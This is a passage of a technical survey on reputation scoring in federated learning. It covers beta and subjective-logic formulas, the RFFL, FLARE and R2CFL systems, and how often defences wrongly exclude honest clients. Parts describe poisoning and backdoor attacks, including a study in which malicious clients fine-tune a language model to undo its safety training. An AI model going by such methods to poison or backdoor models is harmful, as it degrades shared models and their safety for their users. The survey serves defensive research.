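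Rescaling also makes the threshold of $1/(3N)$ much stricter. Without rescaling, a client with a constant round score eventually has a reputation equal to that score, so in a group of ten, any score above 0.033 is enough to stay. With rescaling, the client's reputation settles at its score divided by the total of everyone's scores, so the threshold removes anyone who scores less than a third of the average. If the other nine clients score 0.8, the tenth needs about 0.25 to stay. An honest client with unusual data could score below that, and RFFL doesn't readmit clients it has removed.

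### Counting good and bad rounds

The other approach began in online commerce. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rating for traders based on the number of good results, $G$, and bad results, $B$:

$$R = \frac{G + 1}{G + B + 2}$$

The formula assumes that each trader has an unknown probability $p$ of behaving well, and that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely before there is any evidence. After $G$ good results and $B$ bad ones, the probability density of $p$ is proportional to $p^G (1-p)^B$. This is a beta distribution, and $R$ is its mean. Seven good results and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.8, compared with a plain success rate of 0.875. A trader with no record has a rating of 0.5, and one good result raises it only to 0.67.

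The distribution also shows how certain the rating is. With 7 good results and 1 bad one, the distribution's standard deviation is 0.12. With 70 good and 10 bad, the rating rises slightly to 0.87 and the standard deviation falls to 0.04. A moving average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

To use this method in federated learning, the server has to classify each round score as good or bad. *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023) does this with Shapley values, adding one to a client's good count if its contribution was positive and to its bad count otherwise. This ignores the size of the contribution, so a client that barely helped gets the same credit as one that helped a great deal. Jøsang and Ismail's more flexible version allows fractional results, such as half good and half bad, and can give important transactions more weight.

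They also added a forgetting factor. Before each new result, the server multiplies both counts by a number between 0 and 1, so that old results gradually lose influence. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses a factor of 0.95 and starts each client with one good point and one bad point, which also fade. The total number of points levels off at 20, because 0.95 × 20 + 1 = 20. From then on, each new result has a weight of 1/20, as in a moving average with $a = 0.95$. A newcomer's reputation changes faster than it would under that moving average, because the newcomer has only two points. Its first result has a weight of 34% and moves its reputation from 0.5 to 0.67 or 0.33.

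### Belief, distrust and uncertainty

A beta rating of 0.5 can describe a client with no history or one with fifty good rounds and fifty bad ones. Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence, separates the two cases. It represents an opinion about a client as three numbers that add up to one: belief $b$, distrust $d$ and uncertainty $u$.

Kang and colleagues brought this method to federated learning in their 2019 scheme for mobile networks. The task publisher counts a training iteration as good if the client's update passes its checks and as bad otherwise. It then calculates

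$$b = (1-u)\frac{G}{G+B}, \qquad d = (1-u)\frac{B}{G+B}, \qquad T = b + \gamma u$$

where $T$ is the reputation and $\gamma$ is the share of the uncertainty that counts in the client's favour. For a client with 8 good interactions, 2 bad ones and an uncertainty of 0.2, belief is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and distrust is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If $\gamma = 0.5$, then $T$ = 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.74. A cautious publisher could set $\gamma$ to 0, which gives 0.64, and a trusting one could set it to 1, which gives 0.84.

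Unusually, uncertainty in this scheme is the probability that a data packet is lost between the client and the publisher, so it doesn't fall as evidence accumulates. A client with 800 good interactions and 200 bad ones would also have a reputation of 0.74. A poor connection pulls every reputation towards $\gamma$. At $u = 0.4$, the highest value in the simulations, and $\gamma = 0.5$, a perfect client has a reputation of 0.8 and a client that fails every time has 0.2.

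Kang and colleagues then add three weights:

- **Frequency** compares how often the publisher has dealt with this client with how often it deals with others. A publisher that has worked with a client 30 times, against an average of 20, has a frequency of 1.5, and its opinion counts for more when the scheme combines it with other publishers' opinions.
- **Recency** gives more weight to interactions within a recent period, such as three days.
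- **Effect** gives good and bad interactions different weights.

The formulas come from an earlier scheme for rating roadside communication units, described in *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018). That scheme gives bad interactions more weight than good ones. The 2019 paper describes the reverse, which may be a mistake, since it takes its weight values from the 2018 paper.

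A client's reputation depends on which interactions get the larger weights. As an illustration, recent interactions could have a weight of 0.6 and past ones 0.4, while bad interactions have a weight of 0.6 and good ones 0.4. If the weighted totals replace the plain counts in the formula for belief, the reputation of the earlier client, with 8 good interactions and 2 bad ones, depends on when it failed. With two old failures and eight recent successes, its reputation is still 0.74. With two recent failures, two recent successes and six old successes, it drops to 0.63. If good interactions had the larger weight instead, the client with recent failures would have a reputation of 0.75, and those failures would hardly show.

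To test the scheme, Kang and colleagues simulated ten workers training a model on handwritten digits. Two poisoned the model with wrong labels, four had poor data and four were reliable. In the hardest case they report, the attackers had changed 90% of their labels and the poor data were very unbalanced. Accuracy with two attackers was 76.12%, which they report as 7.7% lower than with one. Accuracy with one attacker was therefore about 84% if the difference is in percentage points, or 82% if it is relative.

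These figures show the damage that attackers do. To measure the benefit of reputation, Kang and colleagues varied the threshold below which the publisher rejects a worker, and accuracy rose as the threshold did. They compared their weighted scheme with plain subjective logic and with a simpler score based on the difference between good and bad events. The simpler score gave better accuracy than the weighted scheme at low thresholds. The two performed equally above 0.35, and all three did above 0.45, so the extra weights made little difference to accuracy at high thresholds. Kang and colleagues argue that the simpler score is too harsh on good workers who make occasional mistakes, but the accuracy results don't measure this.

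The four workers with poor data also complicate the result. Their labels were correct, but each worker had only some of the ten digits, so they were honest clients with non-IID data. Excluding them still counted as a success in the test.

### Evidence from parameters, delays and noise

Later systems kept subjective logic but changed the evidence fed into it. *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues, 2023) describes a browser extension that recognises web pages about sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Users label new pages, and their browsers train a shared model. An earlier classifier, trained on pages collected before Covid-19 became a common topic, recognised only 53% of Covid pages as health pages. The new system had to learn from the first few users who labelled such pages, without letting attackers mislabel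 other pages.

Its server checks each parameter separately. It sorts the clients' values, fits a line through them using a method that tolerates almost half of them being wrong, and measures each value's distance from the line, called the residual. If a value is too far away, the server replaces it with the median and records a bad observation for that client. Otherwise it records a good one. Each client therefore gets one observation per parameter in every round.

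The server turns these counts into a score with a weighted beta formula. With a neutral starting point, it is

$$R = \frac{\kappa G + 1}{\kappa G + \eta B + 2}$$

where $\eta$, the weight of a bad observation, is larger than $\kappa$, the weight of a good one. Uncertainty is $2/(\kappa G + \eta B + 2)$, so here it does shrink with evidence. In a model with 20 parameters, and with $\kappa = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.7$ as an example, a client with no bad observations would score 0.88 for the round, and a client with 15 would score 0.18. The final reputation is an average of recent rounds' scores, with the newest counting most.

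In simulations with 20 parameters, a single attack lowered a client's reputation by at least 25%. When clients kept attacking, 80% of their scores ended below 0.5, roughly half the level of honest clients. Penalties were larger for models with more parameters, because each round supplied more evidence. But one client's parameters are not independent evidence, since they all come from the same training on the same data. If the data are unusual, many parameters may look wrong together, and the formula will give an honest client a bad score with great certainty.

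In *MURIM*, Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) apply subjective logic to whether clients keep their commitments. Each client reports its computing power, and the server calculates how long training should take. The client scores 1 if the actual time matches, 0.5 if there is a small discrepancy, which counts as uncertainty, and 0 if the discrepancy is large. The second test concerns privacy. Clients add random noise to their updates to hide details of their data, and the server sets limits on how much. The server can't observe the noise directly, so it checks whether a client's contribution is far outside the range of the others, and again scores it 1, 0.5 or 0.

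The server multiplies the two results, so a client that fails either test gets a reliability of 0 for that round. Evidence builds up over rounds. The client's payment is a weighted sum of its contribution, its speed and a term that rises steeply with reliability. The first two terms don't depend on reliability, so a fast but unreliable client can still earn something.

Madabushi and colleagues tested 100 clients, ten of which were misreporting. With IID data, every threshold they tried removed all ten and no honest clients. With non-IID handwritten digits, the threshold involved a trade-off:

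| Reliability threshold | Misreporting clients left, of 10 | Honest clients removed, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 |

On non-IID census data, a threshold of 0.10 removed no honest clients, but 0.30 removed ten. A good setting for one dataset may be bad for another. The two tests can also flag honest clients as dishonest when they are only unlucky. The formula for expected delay includes a fixed allowance for everything except computation, so an honest client on a congested network may appear to have exaggerated its computing power.

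### Where a newcomer starts

The starting value is how much the server trusts a client it knows nothing about. Kang and colleagues, Bouchiha and Blanc, and *OpenCLAW-Nexus* all use 0.5. *Fast, Private, and Protected* starts clients at 1, as does *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a design for sensor networks that share information about security threats. *VARS-FL* (2026), another system for connected devices, gives clients without a history a reputation of 0.

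The following table shows the drawback of each choice for a moving average with $a = 0.9$, assuming that a bad client always scores 0 and a good one always scores 1.

| Starting value | Rounds for a bad client to fall below 0.3 | Rounds for a good client to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |

A high starting score lets an attacker keep full influence for longer, while a low one makes honest newcomers wait to gain it. Real attackers' reputations also fall more slowly than the table suggests, because attackers rarely score exactly 0 in a round. In the sensor-network design, which uses the same weight of 0.9, attackers who began reversing their updates in round 10 were below 0.3 by round 30, rather than by round 22 as the table would predict.

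If the starting value is below the threshold and the server selects only clients above it, newcomers can never earn a reputation. *VARS-FL* avoids this by choosing clients at random in the first rounds and reserving some places for random choices after that. If the starting value is high, however, an attacker may be able to claim it repeatedly under new names.

### Losing reputation faster than gaining it

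A plain moving average treats good and bad scores alike. It gives only modest protection against attackers quickly restoring their reputations, although the sensor-network paper says its moving average prevents this. At $a = 0.9$, ten perfect rounds would raise a reputation from 0.3 to 0.76. To make recovery slower than loss, a designer has to treat good and bad scores differently, as Chu and colleagues do by giving bad observations a larger weight.

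Bouchiha and Blanc do it when they update a client's long-term reputation $R$ at the end of a task. If $L$ is the client's reputation within that task, the rule is

$$R_{\text{new}} = m R + (1-m) L$$

where $m$ is larger if $L$ is at least the average long-term reputation of all clients, and smaller if it is below. Suppose the two values are 0.9 and 0.6, and the average is 0.6. A client at 0.8 that earns 0.9 in a task rises only to 0.81. If it earns 0.2 instead, it falls to 0.56, and it then needs twelve tasks at 0.9 to get back to 0.8.

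Because the rule always gives below-average results more weight, they can raise a low reputation faster than above-average results do. With the same values, a client with a reputation of 0.1 rises to 0.16 if it earns 0.7 in its next task, but to 0.26 if it earns only 0.5. Comparing $L$ with the client's own reputation instead of the group average would remove this advantage.

When clients lose reputation faster than they gain it, a filter's mistakes also do more harm, because an honest client needs several good rounds to make up for each wrongful rejection.

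### Forgetting, and moving to a new task

A moving average gradually reduces the weight of old results, whereas a sliding window drops them completely. *VARS-FL* averages a client's last five scores, so a bad score no longer affects the average after five more rounds of participation. It then multiplies the average by $\log(1 + p)$, where $p$ is the number of rounds the client has taken part in. This multiplier can make long participation count for more than quality. For example, a client with an average of 0.4 and ten rounds of participation ranks above one with an average of 0.6 and three rounds. Because the server favours high-ranking clients, they take part in more rounds and rise further, and the places filled at random only partly offset this.

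Old judgements can lose weight as time passes or only as the client takes part in more rounds. Kang and colleagues separate recent from past interactions by date, so a client's good work loses weight while the client is away. In *VARS-FL*, the window moves only when the client takes part, so a client that leaves after a bad score still has that score when it returns.

When a task ends, the server can carry forward all, part or none of a client's reputation. *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds a client's weighted old reputation to a weighted measure of its contribution to the latest task, and favours the clients with the highest totals next time. In Bouchiha and Blanc's full rule, $m$ grows with the number of tasks a client has completed, so a newcomer's first results largely determine its reputation, while a veteran's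 reputation changes slowly. This makes the score more stable, but a veteran that turns bad keeps more of its old reputation.

A client's good record in one kind of task may be a poor guide to how it will do in another. A hospital with excellent X-rays may have badly labelled text, for instance. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* therefore keeps a separate reputation for each field, such as 0.85 for images and 0.42 for language. But a client caught poisoning an image model would then start its first language task at a neutral 0.5. A single number per field doesn't separate data quality, which may well be specific to a field, from willingness to attack, which probably isn't.

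## How does a low reputation shut out a poisoning client, and how often is an honest one shut out?

A server can respond to a low reputation by removing the client, giving its updates less weight, selecting it less often, sending it a poorer copy of the model or paying it less. Only the first three limit poisoning directly. A client that is paid less or gets a poorer model can still send harmful updates, although it has less reason to stay.

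*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) combines changing reputations with financial rewards, penalties and contracts meant to attract clients with good data and fast machines. *Fast, Private, and Protected* selects clients with low reputations for training less often, so they spoil fewer rounds.

Giving a client less weight works only if the server also limits the size of updates. Suppose nine clients have a reputation of 0.8, an attacker has 0.1, and all hold equal amounts of data. In a reputation-weighted average, the attacker's weight is 0.1/7.3, or 1.4%, instead of 10%. But if the attacker multiplies its update by 100, it still moves the model by 1.4 times the original update.

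### Removal for good

RFFL, the system in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, combines three of these responses. Each round has six steps:

1. Every client trains its own copy of the model and uploads its update.
2. The server scales all the updates to the same length and adds them up, weighting each by the client's reputation from the previous round.
3. Each client's round score is the cosine similarity between its update and this total.
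4. The server adds the score to the client's moving average and rescales all the reputations.
5. It permanently removes every client below the threshold of $1/(3N)$ for $N$ clients.
6. It sends each remaining client part of the total, which the client adds to its own copy along with its own update.

The part that client $k$ receives depends on its reputation $r_k$. If the model has $D$ parameters, the server sends only the $q_k$ largest changes, where

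$$q_k = D\, \frac{r_k}{\max_j r_j}$$

If the best client has a reputation of 0.12, a client at 0.06 gets half of the changes. Clients therefore finish with different models, and those with low reputations have learned less from the others.

The main security tests used ten honest clients, each with about 600 images of handwritten digits. The tests also included either two attackers (20% of the number of honest clients) or eleven (110%), so attackers made up 17% or 52% of all clients. The table shows the accuracy of the honest clients' models with IID data. For attacks that used wrong labels, it gives only the best client's accuracy.

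| Attack | FedAvg, 2 attackers | RFFL, 2 attackers | FedAvg, 11 attackers | RFFL, 11 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones labelled as sevens | 96.8% | 93.4% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Updates multiplied by −100 | 10% | 92–94% | 10% | 92–94% |
| Each number replaced by its reciprocal | 9% | 92–94% | 9% | 92–94% |
| Free-riders sending random numbers | 97% | 91–94% | 97% | 92–94% |

RFFL's advantage is largest when attackers send extreme values, probably partly because step 2 scales every update to the same length, whatever the client's reputation. Against free-riders, the plain average did better because the random numbers they send tend to cancel out.

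RFFL didn't reliably remove the clients with wrong labels, even when there were only two. These clients mislabelled only one of the ten digits, so most of their training data was correct and their updates agreed well enough with the combined update. With two attackers, the model classified none of the ones as sevens under RFFL and only 0.2% under FedAvg, so the attack was too weak to test either method. With eleven, it misclassified 48.6% of the ones under FedAvg and still none under RFFL.

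### When attackers outnumber honest clients

Eleven attackers did no more harm than two, which is surprising because RFFL scores clients by their agreement with the group. The reason depends on the attack. Free-riders send random updates that point in different directions, while honest updates point roughly the same way, so the combined update still follows the honest clients even when they are a minority.

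Clients that share the same wrong labels do agree with each other. The researchers also tested five honest clients alongside two, five or ten of these attackers. In almost all the runs, the honest clients' reputations fell below the threshold and only attackers remained. Those runs must include some in which the attackers weren't a majority.

The honest clients' models stayed accurate because removal cut them off from the attack. Each client then trained alone on its own images, which gives about 91% accuracy, while RFFL reaches 96% without attackers. An honest client with 93% has therefore lost more than half the benefit of working together, and the attackers control what is left of the shared model.

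The same thing probably happened with the updates multiplied by −100. Scaling removes the factor of 100 but leaves the minus sign. If the honest updates were all identical, eleven reversed updates would outweigh ten honest ones, and the total would point in the attackers' direction. Honest clients would then score −1 and attackers 1.

RFFL thus protects honest clients from a majority of attackers, but it doesn't protect the shared model. For hospitals that want a common diagnostic tool, that would be a failure. (The next section describes an attack that defeats RFFL's score without a majority.)

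### Less weight instead of removal

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, propose a gentler system, unrelated to NVIDIA's framework of the same name. Its server collects three kinds of evidence about each client:

- **Consistency** is the cosine similarity between the client's update and a running average of its own earlier updates. A sudden change lowers it, but a client that has poisoned the model from the start may look consistent.
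- **Anomaly** depends on how far the update lies from the average of the round's updates, after adjusting for how much each parameter normally varies. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then falls. At a distance of 4.5 it is 0.37.
- **Timing** combines how often the client takes part with how steady its response times are.

The reputation is a weighted average of the three scores. The server changes the weights from round to round, favouring whichever score best separates clients it already suspects from the rest. It then compares each reputation with a threshold:

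$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,c - 0.5\,a$$

Here $c$ measures how far the model has converged, and $a$ is the share of clients that recently looked suspicious. Clients with a reputation at or above the threshold count in full. Those between half the threshold and the threshold count in proportion to their reputation, which the paper calls soft exclusion. The server ignores clients below half the threshold.

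The threshold rises as training stabilizes, because honest updates should vary less by then. It falls when many clients look suspicious, so that the server doesn't reject too many. The lower threshold helps honest clients who are wrongly suspected, but it also helps a large group of attackers. For example, if $c = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.65, and the server ignores a client with a reputation of 0.30. If $a$ rises to 0.4, the threshold drops to 0.50, and the server counts the same client's updates with a weight of 0.6.

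Younesi and colleagues tested 100 clients with non-IID data, selecting ten per round for 200 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, the final accuracy was:

| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Honest 70% of the time, attacking 30% | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
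| Statistical Mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

In the last two attacks, malicious clients imitate the statistics of honest updates. FLARE handled the cruder attacks well, but ALIE ruined the models trained on photographs and house numbers. The paper's text nevertheless describes FLARE as reliably isolating ALIE attackers.

The paper also lists F1 scores for detecting malicious clients, which would be more direct evidence, but they probably measure how well the model classifies images. One score, 0.958, is for a test with no attackers, and the scores for ALIE are the same as the accuracies above (0.863, 0.293 and 0.226).

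Partial weights appear to improve accuracy. When Younesi and colleagues switched off one component at a time, removing soft exclusion, which assigns these weights, reduced accuracy the most, by 8.4 percentage points on average. On photographs, with 30% of clients sending noise, accuracy was 85.1% with soft exclusion and 76.7% without it.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Accuracy doesn't show how many honest clients a defence rejects. Bouchiha and Blanc measured this directly for their own system, R2CFL, and six others. They used 20 clients, six of them malicious, and three image datasets: clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs.

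R2CFL's filter, R2-NNM, first replaces each update with an average of itself and its nearest neighbours. The weights in this average start equal and gradually shift towards neighbours with good reputations. The filter then applies Multi-Krum to the averaged updates, keeping those closest to each other. A client's score for the round depends on whether the filter kept its update and on how close the update was to the others.

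Two of the rival systems are also reputation mechanisms. AutoDFL scores each update by how much it improves the model on validation data. SSMTD compares the update's direction with that of a reference model, considers the client's past behaviour, and rejects updates that score below the median. The other three rivals only filter updates. NNM is R2CFL's filter without the reputations, while FLAME and DeepSight group updates into clusters and reject suspicious ones.

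Two of the attacks, Neurotoxin and A3FL, plant backdoors. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that matter most to normal training, and A3FL adjusts the trigger to suit the model. The third attack, optimised model poisoning, is designed to make the model worse in general without being noticed. The table gives the lowest and highest rates that Bouchiha and Blanc report across the datasets, with both IID and non-IID data.

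| Defence | Backdoors: true positive rate | Backdoors: false positive rate | Model poisoning: true positive rate | Model poisoning: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-NNM | 96–99% | 22–26% | 99–100% | 0.1–0.4% |
| NNM | 95–99% | 24–26% | 99–100% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 96–99% | 25–26% | 99–100% | 0.3–15% |
| FLAME | 96–99% | 38–41% | 99–100% | 15–22% |
| SSMTD | 97–99% | 46–47% | 99–100% | 29% |
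| AutoDFL | 18–98% | 24–31% | 85–100% | 0.1–6% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AutoDFL caught the smallest share of malicious clients, 18.3%, against Neurotoxin with IID traffic signs. Its false positive rates suggest that it rejected about six of the 20 clients in each round. Rejecting six at random would have caught 30% on average, so AutoDFL did worse than chance.

With non-IID data, AutoDFL caught between 39% and 54% of the backdoor attackers on all three datasets, probably because a backdoored update can still improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is all that AutoDFL tests. The filters that compare updates with each other did not have this problem.

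R2-NNM's true positive rate fell from 96% to 86% as the number of clients rose from 20 to 100, while its false positive rate stayed between 22% and 26%. Bouchiha and Blanc explain that honest updates vary more in a larger group, which makes malicious ones harder to separate.

### The effect of a fixed quota

The false positive rates depend heavily on how many clients the server is set to reject. According to Bouchiha and Blanc, Multi-Krum keeps 13 of the 20 updates, so it rejects seven clients each round whatever they did. Only six clients are attackers, so even perfect detection would reject one honest client per round. However, the lowest rates in the table are consistent with rejecting six clients rather than seven.

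A quota also explains why the filters rejected honest clients so much more often in the backdoor tests. The attackers planted backdoors only from round 60 to round 80 and behaved honestly at other times. Suppose Multi-Krum rejects six clients in each of 100 rounds. In the 79 rounds without an attack, all 474 rejections are mistakes. In the other 21, it catches 96% of the 126 malicious updates, so about five of its rejections fall on honest clients. The total is 479 mistakes among 1,874 honest updates, or 25.6%, which is the rate Bouchiha and Blanc report for Multi-Krum on clothing images. During the attack, it would have rejected less than 2% of honest updates.

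In a separate test, Bouchiha and Blanc varied the round in which the attack began. Multi-Krum's false positive rate was 7% when the attack began at round 0, 18% at round 30 and 26% at round 60. They suggest that a later start gives attackers more time to blend in, but a quota of seven rejections per round would produce the same three figures, because a later start means more rounds in which every rejection is a mistake. R2-NNM's rates were lower (0%, 7% and 13%), so it seems to have rejected fewer than seven clients in the rounds before the attack.

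SSMTD's median rule has the same problem more severely, because it always rejects about half the clients. With six attackers among 20 clients, it rejects at least four of the 14 honest ones (29%). With no attack, it rejects ten honest clients in every round.

The quota also limits what we can learn from the tests about non-IID data. Bouchiha and Blanc found almost the same error rates with IID and non-IID data and concluded that their filter handles differences between clients well. But if the number of rejections is fixed, the average error rate will hardly change even if every mistake falls on the same few clients. Suppose a filter rejects the same three of the 14 honest clients in every round and each of the other 11 in one round out of 22. Its false positive rate is 25%, the same as if the mistakes were spread equally across all 14.

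The final reputations in the paper can't settle this, because they come from a simulation. Bouchiha and Blanc took each defence's error rates and, in every simulated round, accepted or rejected each client at random at those rates. For A3FL with non-IID clothing images, the simulated reputations were:

| Defence | Honest clients | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| R2-NNM | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| AutoDFL | 0.77 | 0.42 |
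| SSMTD | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| DeepSight | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Every honest client in the simulation has the same chance of rejection, so none is more likely to be rejected for having unusual data. The DeepSight row also casts doubt on the simulation, because malicious clients ended with scores 0.21 lower than honest ones even though DeepSight never flagged anyone. The simulation must have lowered attackers' scores for some reason other than detection.

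### How much does the memory add?

R2-NNM and NNM differ mainly in their use of reputation, and their true positive rates were within one percentage point of each other in every setting. Reputation therefore had almost no effect on detection within a task. NNM already caught at least 95% of the attackers, so there was little left to improve.

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, found a much larger benefit under harsher conditions. Ten clients, seven of them malicious, trained a simple model to recognise attacks on a 5G network. The server computed the geometric median of the clients' updates, a central point, and measured how far each client's update was from it. A client got full weight up to a distance of 3, no weight from 7 upwards, and partial weight in between. The server multiplied this weight by the client's reputation, a moving average of its earlier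 weights.

The full method reached 98.66% accuracy, compared with 84.77% without reputation and 78.52% with reputation but no check on the current round. Reputation alone did worst because attackers could do damage in the early rounds, before their scores had fallen.

With so many malicious clients, the central point could easily have been wrong. The method may still have worked because the simulated attackers used different attacks, such as reversing labels, adding noise or reversing updates, which pushed the model in different directions. The tests by Sheikhi and colleagues show that memory can help when a filter performs poorly, but not that it would help if most clients were attackers working towards one goal.

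### Which honest clients lose out

Honest clients with rare data are most at risk of being shut out. Most of the methods in this section compare clients with each other, so a filter may reject the same unusual client round after round, and those rejections then count against it. Younesi and colleagues leave protecting clients with "rare but valid data" to future work.

The paper *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what such a client may lose: its reputation, its place in future tasks, payments and chances to collaborate. The client may also decide to stop taking part. In RFFL, a client that avoids removal can still suffer from its low score. When ten clients each held between one and ten different digits, the accuracy of a client's final model had a 0.998 correlation with the accuracy it could have reached alone. RFFL is designed this way to reward good data. But a client that holds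 only a few digits receives the fewest changes, even though it has the most to learn from the others.

When an honest client is shut out, the shared model loses whatever only that client could teach it. This loss is easy to overlook because tests usually report average accuracy. If a rare disease accounts for 1% of the test cases, a model that misses every one of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. In Bouchiha and Blanc's results with three attackers, accuracy also hardly changed when Multi-Krum kept ten updates instead of 13, although its false positive rate rose from 33% to 49%.

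*Fairness in Federated Learning* advises developers to consider whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an attacker. The answer depends partly on how common attackers are. Suppose a filter catches 97% of malicious clients and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, about 11% of the clients it flags are honest, but if only two are malicious, that share rises to about 72%. Most experiments use 20% or more malicious clients, so they make exclusion look safer than it would be in a federation with few attackers.

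In some cases it may be better not to filter. *FairMean* (2026) cites earlier research in which the plain average did better than several robust rules against wrong labels when clients' data differed enough. The filters discarded useful updates along with the poisoned ones. This result applies to clients that train normally on bad labels, but a plain average has no protection against a client that multiplies its update by −100.

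### Ways to spare honest clients

Mixing updates with their neighbours, as R2-NNM does, makes unusual clients stand out less. Suppose four clients' updates are the single numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the server averages each with its two nearest neighbours. The first three become 1, and the last becomes 3. The unusual client's update was 5 away from the average of the others and is now 2 away, so a filter is less likely to reject it.

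Mixing also shrinks the unusual client's influence. The average of the four original numbers is 2.25, the average of the mixed ones is 1.5, and the average without the unusual client would be 1. Mixing therefore keeps part of the client's contribution, but it would do the same for an attacker that sent a 6. In Bouchiha and Blanc's tests, raising the number of neighbours from 3 to 12 cut the false positive rate from 28% to 12%, but with more than ten neighbours the true positive rate started to fall, reaching 94%.

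Softer penalties are another option. R2CFL gives a rejected client some credit if its update was close to the others. If the two parts of the round score count equally, a rejected client at the median distance gets 0.25 instead of 0. FLARE's partial weights do something similar, but too much leniency can lower accuracy. When Sheikhi and colleagues raised the distance at which a client loses all its weight from 7 to 20, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 72.60%. By their own formula, this change was lenient, since a client at a distance of 12 would go from no weight to 47%, but they attribute the drop to excessive strictness.

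A server can also avoid quotas and reject nobody when nobody looks suspicious. In *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), the server first tests whether the clients in a round form one group or two. It rejects clients only if it finds two groups, and then keeps the one that deviates less from past updates. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) describes a filter for non-IID data that blocked all the untargeted attacks in its tests with almost no false positives, and reduced the effects of backdoors.

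Finally, the server can let clients recover from a low reputation, though RFFL does not. *Fast, Private, and Protected* raises the reputation of every client that took part in a good round, including attackers. FLARE is also meant to let unreliable clients recover, but slowly. A client gains 0.05 for a good round and loses 0.15 for a bad one, so it needs three good rounds to make up for each bad one.

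But FLARE's rules may prevent this. In the published algorithm, a client below half the threshold loses another 0.15 each round, apparently even if the server didn't select it. In the experiments, the server also selected only clients that met the reputation requirement. A client that falls too low may therefore never get another chance to send a good update. To make recovery possible, a server has to keep testing clients it doesn't trust, for example by scoring their updates without adding them to the model.

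### Fine-tuning language models

Most of these tests use small image models. Federated learning can also fine-tune a large language model, with each client training on its own private text. Clients usually leave the original parameters unchanged and train small additional matrices, a method called LoRA, but an update may still contain millions of numbers.

Some reputation systems don't work directly for every task. *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, for instance, covers only tasks whose answers the server can mark as right or wrong. Scoring clients on open-ended text would require another method.

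In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious clients could undo a model's safety training. They used ten clients with 500 conversations each and selected three clients per round for 100 rounds. The malicious clients trained on harmful conversations. The researchers then sent the finished model harmful requests and measured how many of its responses passed an automatic safety check.

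In one setting with Llama 3.1 8B, 90.8% of responses passed when no clients were malicious, and 51.7% passed when three out of ten were. Standard defences barely helped. Multi-Krum raised the pass rate to 60.2%, and the best of the seven defences tested raised it to 61.7%. In another setting, most of the seven did worse than FedAvg.

Tao and colleagues' own method uses a simple classifier trained in advance on examples of harmless and harmful updates. One version checks every step of a client's training and keeps counts of good and bad results that fade over time, much like a beta reputation. The client's share of good results determines its weight. This version raised the safety figure to 88.9%. Another version, which averages the client's results from each round, reached 84.4%.

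The classifier becomes less precise as the shared model changes, so both versions stop updating the weights after round 20. A client that turned malicious in round 21 would keep its good weight for the remaining 80 rounds. A third version avoids this problem by having each client train a separate set of matrices just for checking. It did best, at 91.9%, but the client does this extra training itself, so an attacker could presumably train on harmless text. All three versions need labelled examples of malicious updates, and the classifier may not work for a different language model. Tao and colleagues report safety and the quality of the model's answers, but not how often their method penalised honest clients.

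FedLNS needs no examples of attacks. It examines only the parameters that scale and shift the signals between a language model's layers, and it compares each client's changes with the latest changes from every client seen so far. Li and colleagues tested it on small language models trained from scratch, with 200 clients. When 40% of the clients trained on wrong words, all three types of model predicted better with FedLNS than with any of six other defences. The method assumes that clients keep the same identity and don't try to imitate honest changes.

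*Federated Art Chase* (2026) shows that a score can be useful without excluding anyone. It used FLTrust in fine-tuning with ten clients. FLTrust scores each client by comparing its update with one the server computes itself. Honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. No client's score fell to zero in any round, so none was ever shut out completely. The backdoor still almost never worked until all ten clients were malicious, when it succeeded about half the time.

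The difference in trust scores probably explains only part of this. If three of the ten clients were malicious and scored 0.22 while the rest scored 0.40, the malicious clients' combined weight would fall only from 30% to 19%. FLTrust's limit on the length of every update probably also helped.

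## Can a client earn a high score without useful data?

A client with poor data or none can often get a good score for a round by lying about its data, copying earlier work or predicting what the other clients will send. Free-riders have the most reason to try this, and the updates they send may improve the model.

### Simple cheats

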